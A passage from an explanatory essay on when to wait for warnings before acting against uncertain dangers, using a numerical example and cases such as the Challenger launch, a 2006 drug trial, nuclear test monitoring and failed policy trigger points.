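| 0.9 | 4.7 | 22.7 |
| 0.98 | 3.3 | 6.9 |

Two people can therefore agree that the danger has a one-in-five chance of being real and still disagree about whether to wait. Waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is above about 59 per cent for a loss of 100, or about 96 per cent for a loss of 1,000. Anyone who regards the loss as practically infinite will not wait unless a timely warning is certain.

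Better monitoring can make waiting the better choice. If the loss is 1,000 and a monitoring system would raise the chance of a timely warning from 0.9 to 0.98, the government could spend 3 on the system, wait, and still do slightly better than by acting at once.

The example assumes that early action is safe. If acting could itself cause a loss of 1,000, even a 1.3 per cent chance of that loss would make acting about as bad as waiting with a warning probability of 0.9. This is the objection to preventive policing, expressed in numbers. It applies equally to a rushed ban that drives research into secret laboratories, or to a missile shield that leads a rival to build more weapons.

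All the numbers are invented, and nobody can measure w from past cases when a danger has no precedent. The calculation is still useful because it shows what people must estimate before they can defend either choice.

### Where warnings come from

Near misses can provide a warning if the people who see them tell others. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a hillside in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots, who were more willing to admit mistakes to NASA than to the agency that could take away their licences.

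A near miss can also falsely reassure people. On several space shuttle flights before 1986, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because each shuttle returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. In January 1986, engineers warned against launching the shuttle Challenger in cold weather. It was launched anyway, a seal failed, and seven astronauts died.

Releasing a technology in stages limits the harm from the first surprise, as long as people wait between stages. In March 2006 doctors in London gave an experimental antibody to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. The first serious symptoms appeared roughly an hour later, after all six had received it, and all of them needed intensive care. If the doctors had waited a day after the first injection, they would probably have harmed only one person. But staged release gives little warning of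 a danger that appears only on a large scale, or of one that spreads from the first case.

Independent monitoring helps when the people causing a danger want to hide it. The organisation set up to monitor the 1996 nuclear test ban used a worldwide network of instruments to detect all six of North Korea's declared tests, including a very small one in 2006. Air samples similarly exposed illegal CFC-11. Explosions and CFCs leave physical traces far from their source, but many laboratory experiments and computer programs do not.

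### Why trigger points fail

A trigger point is of little use if nobody has to act when it is reached. In 2005 US wildlife officials approved a plan to pump water out of a California river delta that is home to a threatened fish, the delta smelt. The plan included measurable triggers, such as the number of fish killed at the pumps, but when a trigger was reached, officials only had to meet and consider a response. In 2007 a federal judge rejected the plan, partly because it did not guarantee that anyone would protect the fish. Vague thresholds cause a similar problem, because officials can always find a reason to say that a danger has not reached them.

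Even an exact threshold can fail if the people who enforce it have a stake in the outcome. European Union rules limit government budget deficits to 3 per cent of national income. France and Germany both exceeded the limit, and in November 2003 the EU's finance ministers voted to suspend action against them. The figures were not in doubt, but the ministers might one day want the same leniency for their own countries. The EU's highest court later annulled the decision, and in 2005 governments made the rules more flexible.

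Competition also weakens triggers, because a company that stops at an agreed point may lose business to one that never agreed to stop. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. The Thames planners do not have this problem, since no rival city gains when London closes its barrier. Trade restrictions can make staying outside an agreement less profitable, as they did for CFCs.
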